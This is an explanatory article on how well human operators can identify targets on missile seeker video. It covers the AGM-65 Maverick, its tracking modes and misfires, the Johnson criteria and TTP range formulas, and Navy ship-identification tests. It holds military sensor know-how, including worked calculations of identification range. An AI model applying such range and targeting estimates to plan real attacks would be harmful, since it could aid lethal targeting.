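# How well a person can identify a target through a missile seeker's narrow video picture

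## What does an operator see when locking a missile onto a target?

An imaging seeker is a camera that finds and follows a target from the nose of a missile or other guided weapon. Some seekers work in visible light, and others work in infrared, forming a picture from differences in heat. In many of these weapons, the picture also goes to a screen as seeker video, and a person watching it chooses what the weapon will attack. The person does this with a lock, a command that makes the seeker follow one patch of the picture. Some small drones now work in much the same way. How well the person chooses depends on what they can tell about the object at that moment, from the screen and from what they already knew.

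The American AGM-65 Maverick, an air-to-ground missile that pilots have fired mostly at tanks and other vehicles, is a well-documented example. The first Mavericks, delivered in 1972, carried a television camera, and an infrared model followed in 1983. More than 5,000 Mavericks were used in the 1991 Gulf War, according to the U.S. Air Force fact sheet *AGM-65 Maverick*. The missile is still in service, but the original television models are obsolete. According to Air Combat Command's *AGM-65 Maverick* (2022), the newer camera that replaced theirs sees better through haze and allows identification at longer range.

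The infrared model shows the pilot a television-like picture of heat. A vehicle that has stood idle for hours still shows up, and the seeker can lock onto things colder than their surroundings as well as hotter ones. In the early 1980s, the quality of the picture was publicly disputed. Critics said a pilot saw only "a bunch of bright spots". Journalists who watched tapes of test engagements for Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Many Battles of Maverick* (1983) reported that even an untrained eye could make out tanks at a considerable range, with fine detail appearing as the sensor moved closer. The magazine belongs to an association that supports the Air Force, but the two descriptions could both be accurate, because a Maverick pilot has to lock on before launch, when the missile is still far away and the picture shows less detail.

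The infrared Maverick's field of view, the angle of the scene that its picture covers, is only 3 degrees, and the pilot can narrow it to 1.5 degrees for more detail. Published estimates at the time put the missile's useful range against a tank at five to six miles. At five miles, those angles work out to a picture about 1,400 feet across in the wider view and 700 feet in the narrower one. A 23-foot tank seen from the side would fill about a sixtieth of the picture's width in the wider view and a thirtieth in the narrower one. Major Nick Nicolai, an A-10 pilot who flew many of the tests, answered complaints about the narrow view by recalling columns of at least nine tanks at Fort Riley in Kansas. Nine tanks would fit in the wider view at five miles, but each would appear small.

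### From the target area to the launch

A letter to a senator from the audit office of the US Congress (GAO, 1983) describes the general sequence of a Maverick attack. The pilot flies to a starting point, finds the target area, brings the target onto the infrared display, finds it there, locks the missile onto it and launches. The pilot therefore has to find the target twice, in the landscape and on the screen, and correctly judge that both are the same object.

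Cueing, which means pointing the seeker at a place using another sensor, coordinates or another person, helps with this. The tests that GAO reviewed used several cueing aids. Pave Penny detected the spot of a laser that someone else was shining on the target. Pave Tack was a targeting pod, a separate stabilised camera carried by the aircraft and usually sharper than a missile's own seeker. The Wild Weasel aircraft, built to attack air defences, had an electronic sensor that could direct the missile. The F-16 fighter had no such aid at the time. Its navigation system steered the pilot to the area, and the pilot then had to match the view through the canopy with a thermal picture. This is difficult because a tank that stands out to the eye against pale ground may be at nearly the same temperature as the ground.

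Some target selection happens before take-off. Colonel Thomas Ferguson, who directed the Maverick program, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he expected most A-10 attacks to begin with intelligence officers telling the pilot that there were armoured vehicles in a certain place. The pilot then goes there and looks through the Maverick. If he sees vehicles in the expected sort of formation, he "can assume that's his target". Ferguson called it a critical assumption that there would be a great many targets. The pilot is using the picture more to confirm the briefing than to identify the vehicles, and he might see the same shapes even if the briefing were out of date.

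The operator's task also depends on the kind of target. *Operation Desert Storm Air Campaign*, GAO's 1997 review of the Gulf War, distinguishes fixed targets from mobile ones. A pilot attacking a building at a known position has to pick it out from its neighbours. A pilot attacking vehicles may first have to search a broad area, then work out what kind of vehicle is on the screen, whether it is a decoy and whether an earlier strike has already damaged it.

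Maverick is a "launch-and-leave" weapon, meaning that the pilot can turn away after firing while the missile guides itself. The only human knowledge that goes into the attack is therefore what the pilot knew at the lock. Other weapons send their picture back by radio during flight, so the operator can lock later and from closer. Bruns, Bittner and Stevenson (1972), in *Orientation on Dynamic Televisual Target Detection and Identification*, simulated a weapon of this kind at the US Naval Missile Center in California. In their scenario, the operator knows that the missile has reached the general area but not where the target is, and has to detect and identify it in time to lock on.

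### What the tracker follows

Classical trackers, such as the Maverick's, commonly use one of two methods. Both rely on the brightness of picture elements, without using any information about what those elements depict.

A seeker can track a target by following the centre of a bright or dark shape. Schafer Corporation's *USAF Weapon System Evaluation Program* (1999), a contractor's analysis of 86 Maverick launches, describes how the missile's "point track" mode does this. At the lock command, the software examines every pixel and line of one video frame, calculates the centre of the shape the pilot has designated, and places a rectangular gate around it. It then recalculates the centre 30 times a second, using a sample no larger than ten pixels by ten lines, and the missile steers towards that point.

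The other method is to store a patch of the picture and look for the best match in each new frame. Maverick's "area track" mode, for larger targets such as buildings, uses a version of this method. *On-Board Visual Tracking with Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS)* (2012) describes a simple version for a small drone, in which the "target" is a template, either a patch that the operator picks from the live picture or a stored image. The software makes 36 copies of the template, each turned a further 10 degrees, so that it can still find a match when the drone or the object turns. It predicts where the object will be next and searches around that point. To score a match, it subtracts the average brightness from each patch, multiplies the patches pixel by pixel, adds up the products and scales the sum, so that a general change in the light doesn't affect the score. The score, which is 1 for a perfect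 match, measures how alike the two patches are and doesn't identify the object.

In several of the launches that Schafer Corporation analysed, the missile tracked a patch of the picture that was not the intended target. In February 1998 a pilot locked a Maverick onto a ground fire with a steady heat signature similar to a tank's, and the track stayed stable for the whole flight. In June two missiles hit the simulated buildings they were locked onto, but the pilots had misidentified the buildings. A third missile, fired at another building, fell short, apparently because it had locked onto the ground in front. In August two missiles fired at tanks followed fires or hot spots near them, and another pilot locked onto debris from a building that had already been attacked.

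Critics had made similar complaints years earlier. In *Maverick Makes Perfect Score*, a 1985 Los Angeles Times news report, they contended that rocks heated by the midday sun had easily misled the missile in earlier tests. Hughes, the manufacturer, called the criticism out of date. Lieutenant General Lawrence Skantze, then in charge of Air Force research and development, had acknowledged in 1983 that hot rocks and cannon fire could fool the trackers of the 1970s. The program had since replaced its analogue tracker with a digital one, but the 1998 launches show that the later tracker could still remain locked on a fire.

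A missile can hold a steady lock after it has stopped following the patch the pilot chose. Schafer's engineers found that 14 of 90 missiles of one model, fired at small targets from 1993 onwards, had flown over their targets. The likely cause was a gate that expanded too slowly as the target grew larger in the picture, which shifted the calculated centre away from the real one. In the flight they examined most closely, the missile kept guiding smoothly to the wrong point until it hit the ground, and its data contained no signal of a broken lock. Any knowledge of what the object is has to come from the person or from information gathered earlier.

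### Five links between the object and the judgement

Bruns and colleagues listed five factors that affect whether an operator can find and identify something on a television screen, in the order the light and signal pass through them: the target, the environment (when viewing from the air, mostly the atmosphere between target and sensor), the sensor, the display and the observer. They thought it pointless to debate which mattered most, since enough degradation in any one makes the whole system fail.

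The target may not stand out. A camouflaged tank can blend into green vegetation on a television seeker, as Air & Space Forces Magazine conceded while defending the missile. Navy pilots using Walleye, a television-guided bomb, told GAO that they sometimes could not distinguish a target from its shadow. Good contrast helps operators detect a target much more than it helps them identify it. When Bruns and colleagues showed 16 people simulated attacks on model buildings, contrast accounted for 23 percent of the variation in the range at which they detected a building, but less than 3 percent of the variation in whether they identified it correctly.

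Weather and dust can degrade the picture even in a desert. During the Gulf War, the region had its worst winter weather in 14 years, and clouds covered at least a quarter of the sky on 31 of the war's 43 days. GAO found that haze, humidity, smoke and dust also degraded infrared and television sensors.

Television sensors need light and visual contrast, and infrared sensors need a difference in temperature. Both lose detail with distance. Some F/A-18 pilots bombed from high altitude, as much as seven miles from their targets, and at that range even aircraft hangars looked "tiny" and were hard to recognise.

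Display failures get less attention. Bruns and colleagues wrote that television cameras had become so sensitive to contrast that engineers could build a tracker to follow an object the monitor could not show. A seeker can therefore, in principle, stay locked on something its operator cannot see. In one of the 1998 exercises, a pilot could not get any missile video in the cockpit, although the missile was transmitting a good picture to the engineers on the ground.

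The final step in identification depends on the observer. In the 1972 experiment, differences between the 16 viewers, all with normal or corrected eyesight, explained more of the variation in identification range than either the contrast or the shape of the building. Observer error probably caused the building misidentifications of June 1998, though Schafer's analysis does not rule out a poor picture as a contributing cause.

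### What it means to identify a tank

Bruns and colleagues divided "finding" an object into three stages, taken from a 1968 report by a committee on military vision. Detection is seeing that something of possible interest is there, such as a warm patch on a hillside. Recognition is telling the class of object, for example that the patch is a tank and not a truck because it has a hull and a turret. Identification is telling the specific type, such as the model of tank. Each stage takes more detail than the one before. Engineers measure that detail in cycles, each a pair of one dark and one light bar across the target. N50 is the number of cycles at which half of observers answer correctly.

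Bruns and colleagues gave "a friendly Sherman tank" as their example of identification, which combines two facts. A sharp enough picture can show the tank's shape, which identifies it as a Sherman. Knowing the model does not establish that the tank is friendly, because that depends on who is inside, and armies buy, lend and capture one another's tanks.

Much of the research uses terms even more loosely. Bruns and colleagues noted that many writers on these systems used "identification" to mean both recognition and identification, and they did the same. A high "identification" score in such a study may mean only that people could tell a tank from a truck. In their experiment, identification meant choosing the right one of five building shapes from photographs, mostly by comparing height with width. They admitted this was "not usually the task required of an airborne observer".

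Positive identification differs in kind from the other three. In current military usage, it means reasonable certainty, based on all available information, that an object is a lawful target. For the tank on the hillside, this includes whose it is and whether it is still a legitimate target. The Air Force's 1979 operating concept for the infrared Maverick, which GAO quoted, used the term more narrowly to mean telling friendly from enemy targets. It required pilots to do this before firing the missile in close support of troops. A January 1983 revision named some ways to do this: a laser spot picked up by Pave Penny or instructions from a controller on the ground or in the air, both of which come from outside the seeker video.

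The missile's defenders did not dispute this. Air & Space Forces Magazine conceded that no device in existence could distinguish an enemy tank from a friendly one at any reasonable standoff range. Nicolai, the A-10 pilot, said he would not fire until he was satisfied that the target was an enemy, and that he judged by the tanks' features, where they were pointing and how they stood in relation to each other. This is sensible, but its reliability depends on the context. Conditions in the Gulf War were favorable. Iraqi units deployed their tanks in predictable patterns, and many on the front line stayed put for nearly six weeks, so pilots had little difficulty telling them from friendly forces. Even there, pilots told GAO that they could not always tell whether a presumed target was a tank or a truck, or whether an earlier strike had already destroyed it.

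## How much detail does identification take, and at what range is it there?

Most estimates of how far away a person can identify a vehicle through a camera go back to work John Johnson did in the 1950s at a US Army laboratory at Fort Belvoir, Virginia. The Army was developing image intensifiers, which brighten a dim scene. Its engineers could measure the finest pattern of bars an intensifier showed, but they wanted to know how far away a soldier using it could recognise a truck.

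Donohue (1991), in *Introductory Review of Target Discrimination Criteria*, describes how Johnson measured the detail an observer needs. He moved a target away until an observer could only just detect it through the intensifier. He then put a pattern of dark and light bars with the same contrast as the target in the view, and made the bars finer until the observer could only just separate them. The number of bar pairs, or cycles, that fitted across the target's smallest dimension, usually its height, was the number needed for detection. He did the same for orientation (telling which way the target faces), recognition and identification.

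Johnson presented his results in October 1958. Across nine targets, most of them vehicles, detection took 1.0 cycle on average, orientation 1.4, recognition 4.0 and identification 6.4. On a tank 2.3 metres high, one cycle means bars more than a metre thick, so the tank is little more than a blob. At 6.4 cycles, each bar is 18 centimetres thick. The numbers varied between vehicles (identification took 5 cycles for a half-track and 8 for a truck) but did not depend on distance. An engineer could therefore measure a device once with a bar chart and calculate the rest, instead of repeating the trial for every vehicle.

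Johnson's experiments were less precise than their later reputation suggests. Donohue, who reviewed them for the Air Force, complained that Johnson published averages without the raw data, did not describe his observers or the backgrounds, and did not define his four tasks. The Air Force wanted to use the numbers in software that predicted sensor ranges to within 20 percent. Donohue thought this was highly unlikely to work without significant changes, because the variation between the nine targets alone was about 25 percent.

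In 1974 Johnson and a colleague, Walter Lawson, extended the method to infrared sensors and restated the numbers as N50 values, the cycles needed for a 50 percent chance of success. They also lowered the number for recognition to 3. According to *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015), a 1990 Army model called ACQUIRE used 0.75 cycles for detection, 3 for recognition and 6 for identification, which are the values engineers now usually quote.

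People therefore misidentify a target with six cycles across it half the time. *Target Acquisition Performance Modeling of Infrared Imaging Systems* (Ratches, Vollmerhausen and Driggers, 2001) makes clear that the 50 percent describes a group of people. It is also an average over a group of vehicles. If three observers each try to identify three vehicles and give six correct answers out of nine, the probability is 67 percent, even if everyone got the same vehicle wrong. The probability doesn't measure how sure any of them felt.

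### From cycles to kilometres

Two formulas turn these numbers into ranges. The first gives N, the number of cycles that the picture resolves across the target:

N = F × S / R

F is the finest pattern the operator can see on the screen, in cycles per milliradian. S is the target's size in metres, and R is the range in kilometres. A milliradian is the angle one metre covers at one kilometre, so the units cancel. Doubling the range halves the number of cycles.

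The second formula gives P, the probability of success:

P = (N/N50)^E / (1 + (N/N50)^E), where E = 2.7 + 0.7(N/N50)

When N equals N50, P is 50 percent. Doubling the number of cycles raises P to 94 percent, and halving it lowers P to 11 percent. The exponent E comes from fitting the curve to test results, not from a theory of vision. The formula also does not include time. Hixson, Jacobs and Vollmerhausen (2004) point out in *Target detection cycle criteria when using the Targeting Task Performance Metric* that N50 for detection is based on the assumption that the observer can look for as long as necessary.

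This example assumes a seeker that resolves 250 TV lines across a 1.5-degree field of view, and a target 2.3 metres high seen in clear air with good contrast. The field of view is the narrower of the infrared Maverick's two, but the 250 lines are not a published figure for the missile. Two TV lines make a cycle, so the picture is 125 cycles wide. The view is 26.2 milliradians wide, so F is about 4.8 cycles per milliradian and N is about 11 divided by the range in kilometres. The table shows the results, with a 3-degree view for comparison.

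| Task | N50 | 50% range, 1.5° view | 50% range, 3° view | Success at 5.5 km, 1.5° view | Success at 5.5 km, 3° view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.75 | 14.6 km | 7.3 km | 99% | 74% |
| Recognition | 3 | 3.7 km | 1.8 km | 22% | 4% |
| Identification | 6 | 1.8 km | 0.9 km | 4% | under 1% |

At 5.5 km (3.4 miles), the narrower view puts two cycles across the target. Nearly everyone would see that something was there, about one in five would recognise it as a tank, and one in 25 would identify the model. To identify it nine times out of ten, the operator would need about 10.5 cycles and would have to come within just over a kilometre. At five miles, the lower estimate of the Maverick's useful range, this imaginary seeker would give a 92 percent chance of detection and a 1 percent chance of identification.

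Other work gives similar figures. *Performance Modelling of Electro-optical Devices for Military Target Acquisition* (Das and Singh, 2019) uses the same probability formula to calculate that an average thermal imager could recognise a tank at about 3.5 km in clear weather. *Display Size* (Self, 1988), a survey for the US Air Force, describes a 1967 experiment in which Hollanda, Scott and Harabedian asked people to match degraded pictures of 25 military vehicles to scale models, without rushing them. With four scan lines across the vehicle, people chose correctly between 5 and 35 percent of the time, depending on the vehicle. With 30 lines, they were right at least 90 percent of the time. The experimenters thought 20 lines was the minimum that would usually give satisfactory results. If every line is resolved, 20 lines equal ten cycles, for which the formula predicts 88 percent.

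Self warns, however, that the number of details a viewer can resolve across a target is always smaller than the number of scan lines crossing it, and often much smaller. A poorly focused lens or a vibrating camera blurs the picture without reducing the number of scan lines. One researcher in the 1970s estimated that his television system needed three scan lines to show a cycle, instead of the ideal two. If the 250 lines in the example were scan lines on a system like that, every range would shrink by a third, and the 50 percent range for identification would be 1.2 km.

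The calculated ranges also depend on how target size is measured. Johnson used the smallest dimension, but ACQUIRE and later models use both height and width, usually by taking the square root of the area the sensor sees. For a set of twelve tracked military vehicles seen from all sides, that square root averages 3.1 metres. Using 3.1 metres instead of 2.3 would lengthen every range in the table by about 35 percent and put the 50 percent identification range at 2.5 km.

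The N50 values are the least certain part of the calculation. Sjaardema and colleagues report a 2003 study of twelve tanks without fuel drums, raised radars or other giveaway features. N50 was 7.5 for visible-light pictures and 11.5 for infrared, possibly because infrared doesn't show details such as paint colour. At 11.5 cycles, the example's identification range drops below one kilometre. Viewing angle can also change the number of cycles needed. When Johnson and Lawson tested a single observer with a model battleship, recognition took about 3 cycles from the side and 5.5 from near the bow.

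### A wider view costs detail

The 3-degree view halves every range because the same 250 lines cover twice the angle. The operator sees more ground, but with half as many cycles across each vehicle at a given distance. A designer can widen the view without losing range only by adding resolution. A seeker with 500 resolved lines across 3 degrees would match the ranges of the narrower view in the example.

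For a 50 percent chance of identifying the target at 5.5 km, the seeker would have to spread its 250 lines over only half a degree. At that distance, half a degree covers a strip of ground 48 metres wide, compared with 144 metres for the 1.5-degree view and 288 metres for the 3-degree view. With so narrow a view, an operator who pointed the seeker slightly wrong would not see the target at all.

Rusis and Snyder measured this trade-off in a 1965 experiment that Self describes. They filmed the ground from a low-flying aircraft and showed the film to 30 students on an eight-inch television, using three fields of view between about 8 and 34 degrees wide. The students had to find targets such as boats, houses and a factory as early as possible. With a narrower view, they recognised fewer targets but did so from farther away.

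Many sensors have two fields of view for this reason, a wide one for searching and a narrow one for checking. *The Targeting Task Performance (TTP) Metric* (Vollmerhausen and Jacobs, 2004) reports that in Army search experiments, observers using a good imager with many targets present typically switched views three times before they found one. When an observer confirmed a target in the narrow view, the experimenters counted it as a detection in the wide view. This partly explains why detection seems to need so few cycles. With so few, observers also get many false alarms, which they have to rule out by looking more closely.

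### Haze, weak contrast, noise and clutter

The worked example assumes good contrast and clear air. With less contrast, the finest bars disappear first, so F gets smaller. Das and Singh give measurements for a thermal imager that show how much more contrast finer patterns need. To show a pattern of one cycle per milliradian, the imager needed a temperature difference of about 0.05°C. It needed 0.16°C at two cycles per milliradian, 1.7°C at four, and 5.7°C at five.

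The example tank is 1.25°C warmer than its background. On that imager's curve, the finest detail visible at this temperature difference is about 3.7 cycles per milliradian if the air absorbs nothing. If haze removes half of the difference, the limit falls to about 3.2, which shortens the range by roughly a sixth. If it removes nine-tenths, the limit falls to 1.8 and the range halves. A light haze may therefore do little harm to the picture of a hot vehicle, but it may do more harm when the vehicle is nearly as cool as the ground, because there is less contrast to begin with.

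Haze also weakens the signal more at longer ranges, because the light or heat passes through more of it. In a simplified calculation, Sjaardema and colleagues compare air that lets through all of the signal with air that lets through an average of 10 percent. The probability of detection falls from 98 to 87 percent at 5 km and from 85 to 32 percent at 10 km. In Das and Singh's calculations, poor weather cut the range for recognising a tank from about 3.5 km to 2 km.

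An operator can turn up the gain to make a faint target brighter, but this also amplifies the sensor's noise. In Vollmerhausen and Jacobs's thermal pictures of a tank that has cooled down, the tank is invisible at normal gain, and at higher gain it appears in a grainy picture that hides its details. Johnson's method tends to be too optimistic for such pictures, because people need more cycles across the target when noise limits the picture than when blur does. Blur may still be a worse problem than noise. When Air Force photo-interpreters ranked 250 military scenes in a 1981 study, adding noise to a blurred picture affected their judgements much less than adding blur to a noisy one.

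Clutter means other things in the scene that look like targets or distract from them, such as rocks and bushes. David Schmieder and Marshall Weathersby tested its effect on detection in the early 1980s. They measured clutter by how much the brightness varied within patches about twice the target's height, averaged over the whole scene. According to Donohue, N50 for detection was 0.5 cycles in low clutter, 1.0 in moderate clutter and 2.5 in high clutter. With two cycles across the target, as in the example at 5.5 km, people would nearly always detect it in low clutter. In high clutter they would detect it 30 percent of the time, so the 99 percent in the table applies only to a fairly plain background.

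Vollmerhausen and Jacobs say that clutter can change the range at which an observer finds a target by a factor of four, more than almost any feature of the sensor's design can. Clutter also hinders automatic detectors. *SCR-Guided Difficulty-Aware Optimization for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) treats clutter, not sensor noise, as the main source of difficulty in most infrared scenes.

### How large the picture has to be

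A seeker can resolve a detail that the operator can't see because the screen is too small or too far away. Self cites a 1971 complaint by Lucien Biberman, a specialist in imaging systems, that many existing and planned aircraft displays required eyesight four to ten times sharper than their users had. Cockpits have little room for a large screen, and the pilot also needs space to eject.

Identification depends on the angle that the target's image covers at the viewer's eye, measured in arcminutes, or sixtieths of a degree. Self concludes from many experiments that the image should cover 10 to 20 arcminutes and contain at least 8 to 12 resolved lines. In an aircraft, the screen is typically about 28 inches from the pilot's eyes. At that distance, 12 arcminutes is about a tenth of an inch.

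In the worked example, the target at 5.5 km fills 1.6 percent of the picture's width. It would cover just under 10 arcminutes on a screen five inches wide, 12 on one about six inches wide, and 20 on one ten inches wide.

Enlarging the picture doesn't add detail, though, and can make the target harder to recognise. In a 1967 experiment with aerial photographs, people did worse when each resolved line covered more than three arcminutes. A six-inch screen with 250 lines is already at that limit, so the ten-inch screen would mostly enlarge the blur. The target would still have only four lines across it, half of Self's minimum.

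If the screen is too small, the pilot can't see all the detail in the picture. On a three-inch screen, each of the 250 lines would cover about 1.5 arcminutes. A person with good eyesight can separate lines that fine in a laboratory, but Self puts the limit in a low-flying, shaking aircraft at two to three arcminutes. A pilot with a limit of 2.5 arcminutes would resolve only about 150 lines, and every range in the table would be about 40 percent shorter.

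Display brightness also affects how much detail an operator can see. Pilots flying at night without goggles keep their displays very dim so that their eyes stay adapted to the dark, and Vollmerhausen and Jacobs note that the eye then loses its ability to see small differences in contrast. This affects the operator much as haze does, even when the air is clear and the sensor is working perfectly.

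### Why the Army replaced Johnson's criteria

Johnson's method scores a picture only by the finest pattern the viewer can see. Two sensors with the same limit get the same score, even if one shows coarser patterns far more clearly. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs, who worked at the Army's night vision laboratory, argue that the method worked for decades because sensors were alike, so an improvement in the finest visible detail usually meant an improvement in everything else.

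This stopped being true with digital sensors, which sample the scene with a grid of separate detectors. The finest pattern they can show depends largely on the spacing of the grid, so it is a poor guide to the quality of the rest of the picture. Software can also make a target easier to identify by sharpening edges without changing that limit, and Johnson's method can't predict the benefit.

The replacement, the Targeting Task Performance (TTP) metric, counts how clearly the viewer can see detail at every scale. It starts with the contrast threshold, the weakest contrast at which a person looking at the screen can still make out bars of a given fineness. This takes into account the blur and noise of the sensor, the display and the limits of the eye. The metric is then:

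TTP = ∫ √(C / T(f)) df

C is the target's contrast after passing through the air, and T(f) is the contrast threshold for a pattern of fineness f, in cycles per milliradian. The integral adds up the results from the coarsest visible pattern to the finest. A pattern that is only just visible counts as 1, and one with four times the threshold contrast counts as 2. Because of the square root, extra contrast helps less and less once a detail is easy to see. Johnson's number is in effect the same sum with every visible pattern counting as 1.

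Vollmerhausen and Jacobs describe a sample sensor for which the finest visible pattern is 6.5 cycles per milliradian when the target has a contrast of 0.13. Halving the contrast lowers this limit to about 5.9, so Johnson's method predicts a 9 percent loss of range. But the TTP value falls by about 30 percent, because all coarser details become fainter too.

The remaining steps resemble the older method. Multiplying TTP by the target's size and dividing by the range gives V, the new count of cycles. V50 is the count needed for 50 percent success. The probability curve has the same form as before, but with E = 1.51 + 0.24(V/V50), which makes it flatter. Twice the count needed for 50 percent success now gives an 80 percent chance instead of 94 percent, and half that count gives 24 percent instead of 11.

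To test the TTP metric, the laboratory took thermal pictures of twelve tracked vehicles, each from twelve angles, and degraded them by adding different amounts of blur and noise or by reducing the contrast. The observers, an average of 15 per experiment, were soldiers who had first learned to identify at least 95 percent of the vehicles in good pictures. The TTP predictions differed from the soldiers' scores by an average of 4.6 percentage points, and by 21 at worst. Predictions from Johnson's criteria differed by an average of 10 points, and by 32 at worst. In further tests with pictures from simulated digital sensors, Johnson's criteria consistently predicted scores that were too low, while the TTP predictions fitted well.

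The new metric is clearly better at predicting how a change in the sensor will affect people's scores. The laboratory was testing its own invention, but it used the same pictures and observers for both methods, and the difference is large. The test was easier than an attack because the soldiers looked at still pictures and knew that each showed one of twelve vehicles they had just studied. Even so, about one answer in ten was wrong however good the picture was. The researchers couldn't explain these mistakes by image quality, training or apparent motivation, and they removed them from the data before comparing the scores with the predictions.

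They also removed lucky guesses, which lowered the older numbers. A person choosing between a tank, a truck and an armoured personnel carrier will be right a third of the time by guessing alone. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs calculate that if an N50 of 3 for this task includes guesses, it becomes about 5.4 without them. For identification among six vehicles, an N50 of 6 becomes about 7.4.

Hixson and colleagues found that one of Johnson's cycles corresponds to about 2.7 of the new ones for recognition and identification. With this ratio and the correction for guessing, the 50 percent ranges in the worked example fall from 3.7 to 2.0 km for recognition and from 1.8 to 1.5 km for identification. At 5.5 km, the chances become about 17 percent for recognition and 11 percent for identification. The conversion is rough because the ratio varies with the sensor, and a proper calculation needs the sensor's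 full contrast curve. But the conclusion is much the same with either set of figures, and the operator will seldom be able to tell what kind of tank it is from the picture alone at 5.5 km.

### What the predictions leave out

The main limit of both methods is that they don't account for how hard a particular set of vehicles is to tell apart, which only an experiment can show. "The target is not in the model," Vollmerhausen and Jacobs write. The new metric, for example, measures how good the picture is. In one of the laboratory's own experiments, the soldiers did much better than this metric predicted on low-contrast pictures with sharpened edges, and the error at first looked systematic. The researchers then noticed that the pictures they had chosen for the least blurred group happened to show unusually good clues to the vehicles' identities. When they reassigned the pictures to different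 levels of blur, the error disappeared.

For this reason, they say that nobody can say how far away a sensor can identify a Russian T-72 tank without knowing what else it might be. A T-72 is easier to distinguish from an American M60 than from another Russian tank, the T-62. When the laboratory removed three vehicles that resembled others in its set of twelve, V50 for identifying the remaining nine fell from 23.3 to 20.0 with the same sensor. An operator in combat may not know which vehicles are in the area, and may never have studied some of them.

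The Army has since built the TTP metric into a larger program, the Night Vision Integrated Performance Model. According to an abstract from SPIE, a professional society for optics, the user enters details of the target, atmosphere, optics, detector, electronics and display, and the program gives probabilities of detection, recognition and identification. The abstract adds that the program is complicated and that getting correct answers takes experience. Another SPIE abstract describes an experiment that compared the program's predictions with people's answers and also tested people on pictures with artificial vibration, which imitates a common problem for cameras on moving aircraft.

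These models predict the average score of a group. Sjaardema and colleagues reviewed more than 150 papers on the subject and found that hardly any of the models account for differences between observers. They cite one comparison of real people's results in war-game simulations with those of statistically identical computer-generated observers. The real scores varied much more than chance could explain. Two pilots looking at the same two-cycle picture may therefore have quite different chances of recognising the target, although the formula predicts 22 percent for both.

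## How well did people identify targets on simulated seeker video?

The range formulas predict an average score for people who can look at a picture for as long as they like. The operator of an anti-ship missile may have only a few seconds to identify each ship and decide whether to attack it. The US Navy tested both decisions in 1979 at its Naval Weapons Center in China Lake, California. It was interested in missiles that radio their seeker video back to an operator. An earlier analysis by Ronald Erickson, a researcher at the center, had assumed that inspecting a ship takes about four seconds.

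*Effects of Image Exposure Time and Size on Ship Identification on Television* (Whitehurst and Grossman, 1980) describes a test in which 12 Navy pilots and bombardier-navigators watched recordings of scale-model ships on a dark cloth that represented a calm sea. The target was the same warship throughout. In each trial, the crew member saw five ships one at a time, in random order: the target, two other warships and two merchant ships. The images were 7, 10 or 13 TV lines high and stayed on a nine-inch screen for 2, 4 or 6 seconds. For a seeker with a 5-degree field of view, those heights correspond to ranges of about 26, 18 and 15 km. At 7 lines, the longest ship was a quarter of an inch long on the screen.

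Each person answered in two ways. While a ship was on the screen, or in the two seconds after it disappeared, they could say "target". They were told that saying this committed them to attacking the ship, and that they should stay silent if uncertain. After the fifth ship, they had to press a button for the one they thought was the target, even if they were guessing. The table gives the results, with 120 trials in each row.

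| Image height | Viewing time | Forced choices that were right | Commitments to attack | Commitments that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 lines | 2 s | 50% | 13 | 6 |
| 7 lines | 4 s | 50% | 16 | 10 |
| 7 lines | 6 s | 38% | 13 | 5 |
| 10 lines | 2 s | 82% | 56 | 47 |
| 10 lines | 4 s | 88% | 92 | 86 |
| 10 lines | 6 s | 93% | 97 | 90 |
| 13 lines | 2 s | 88% | 84 | 75 |
| 13 lines | 4 s | 94% | 98 | 91 |
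| 13 lines | 6 s | 93% | 104 | 96 |

At 7 lines, the crews could usually tell that a ship was a warship but knew little about which one it was. Of their 194 wrong forced choices, 184 were other warships, and one warship accounted for 61 of them. The crews averaged 46 percent correct, compared with 20 percent for a random guess among all five ships and 33 percent for a random guess among the three warships.

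Looking for longer did not help with the smallest images. The score dropped at six seconds, and Whitehurst and Grossman suggest that people may have found it hard to remember barely visible features for that long. The drop may also have been chance, since viewing time had no statistically significant effect on the forced choices. Image size accounted for more than 60 percent of the variation in both kinds of answer.

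With larger images, viewing time did affect how willing the crews were to attack. At 10 lines, they committed to attack in 56 of 120 trials after two seconds, 92 after four and 97 after six. Whitehurst and Grossman concluded that four seconds was nearly as good as any longer time they tested, which supports Erickson's assumption for images of at least 10 lines.

### The crews' commitments to attack

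At 7 lines, the crews declined to attack in 318 of 360 trials, which was sensible because they could see too little detail. They committed to attack in the other 42 and were wrong in half of them. Although they were told to speak only if they felt sure, they were right hardly more often than when they had to guess, so feeling sure enough to attack was clearly not a reliable sign of being right. The true error rate could be well above or below half, because 42 is a small number and one crew member made 16 of these commitments, eight of them wrong.

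The number of wrong commitments barely changed as the picture improved, from 21 at 7 lines to 22 at 10 and 24 at 13. The number of right ones rose from 21 to 223 and then to 262. At 7 lines, the crews avoided mistakes mostly by not attacking. They attacked far more often at 10 and 13 lines, and were right about 91 percent of the time.

Even at 13 lines, about one attack in 12 was on the wrong ship. The wrong ship was nearly always another warship, which in a real attack might belong to the same enemy fleet or to a neutral navy. The experiment cannot show how serious such a mistake would be, because the ship models had no nationality.

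### Confirming an expected ship and naming an unknown one

The crews' task was easier than "identification" suggests, because they knew which ship they were looking for, had its photograph in front of them, and only had to decide which of five images matched it. Whitehurst and Grossman compared their results with Whitehurst's earlier experiments at the same center and estimated the image height needed for 90 percent correct answers in each task.

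People needed about 9 lines to pick out the expected ship from the five, and about 25 to name which of four warships was on the screen. The comparison is rough because Whitehurst and Grossman got the second figure by extending a curve beyond the sizes anyone had tested, and the ships and viewing angles also differed. For the 5-degree seeker in their study, 9 lines correspond to a range of about 20 km and 25 lines to about 7 km. An operator who knows which ship to expect might therefore identify it at nearly three times the distance.

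Part of this advantage comes from requiring people to answer. When they could choose not to, and not answering counted as a failure, the estimate for the expected ship rose from 9 lines to about 18, which is also an extrapolated figure. This is closer to an operator's real decision, because an operator doesn't have to pick one of five ships. At 18 lines the range is about 10 km, roughly half the range when an answer is required.

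People needed 16 to 21 lines to tell a warship from a merchant ship, more than they needed to pick out one known warship in a forced choice. Telling the two types apart is usually the easier task, but someone looking for a particular ship can concentrate on a few features, such as the position of its mast, while someone sorting unfamiliar ships has to consider many shapes. The number of lines needed depends on what the operator already knows, which Johnson's criteria don't account for.

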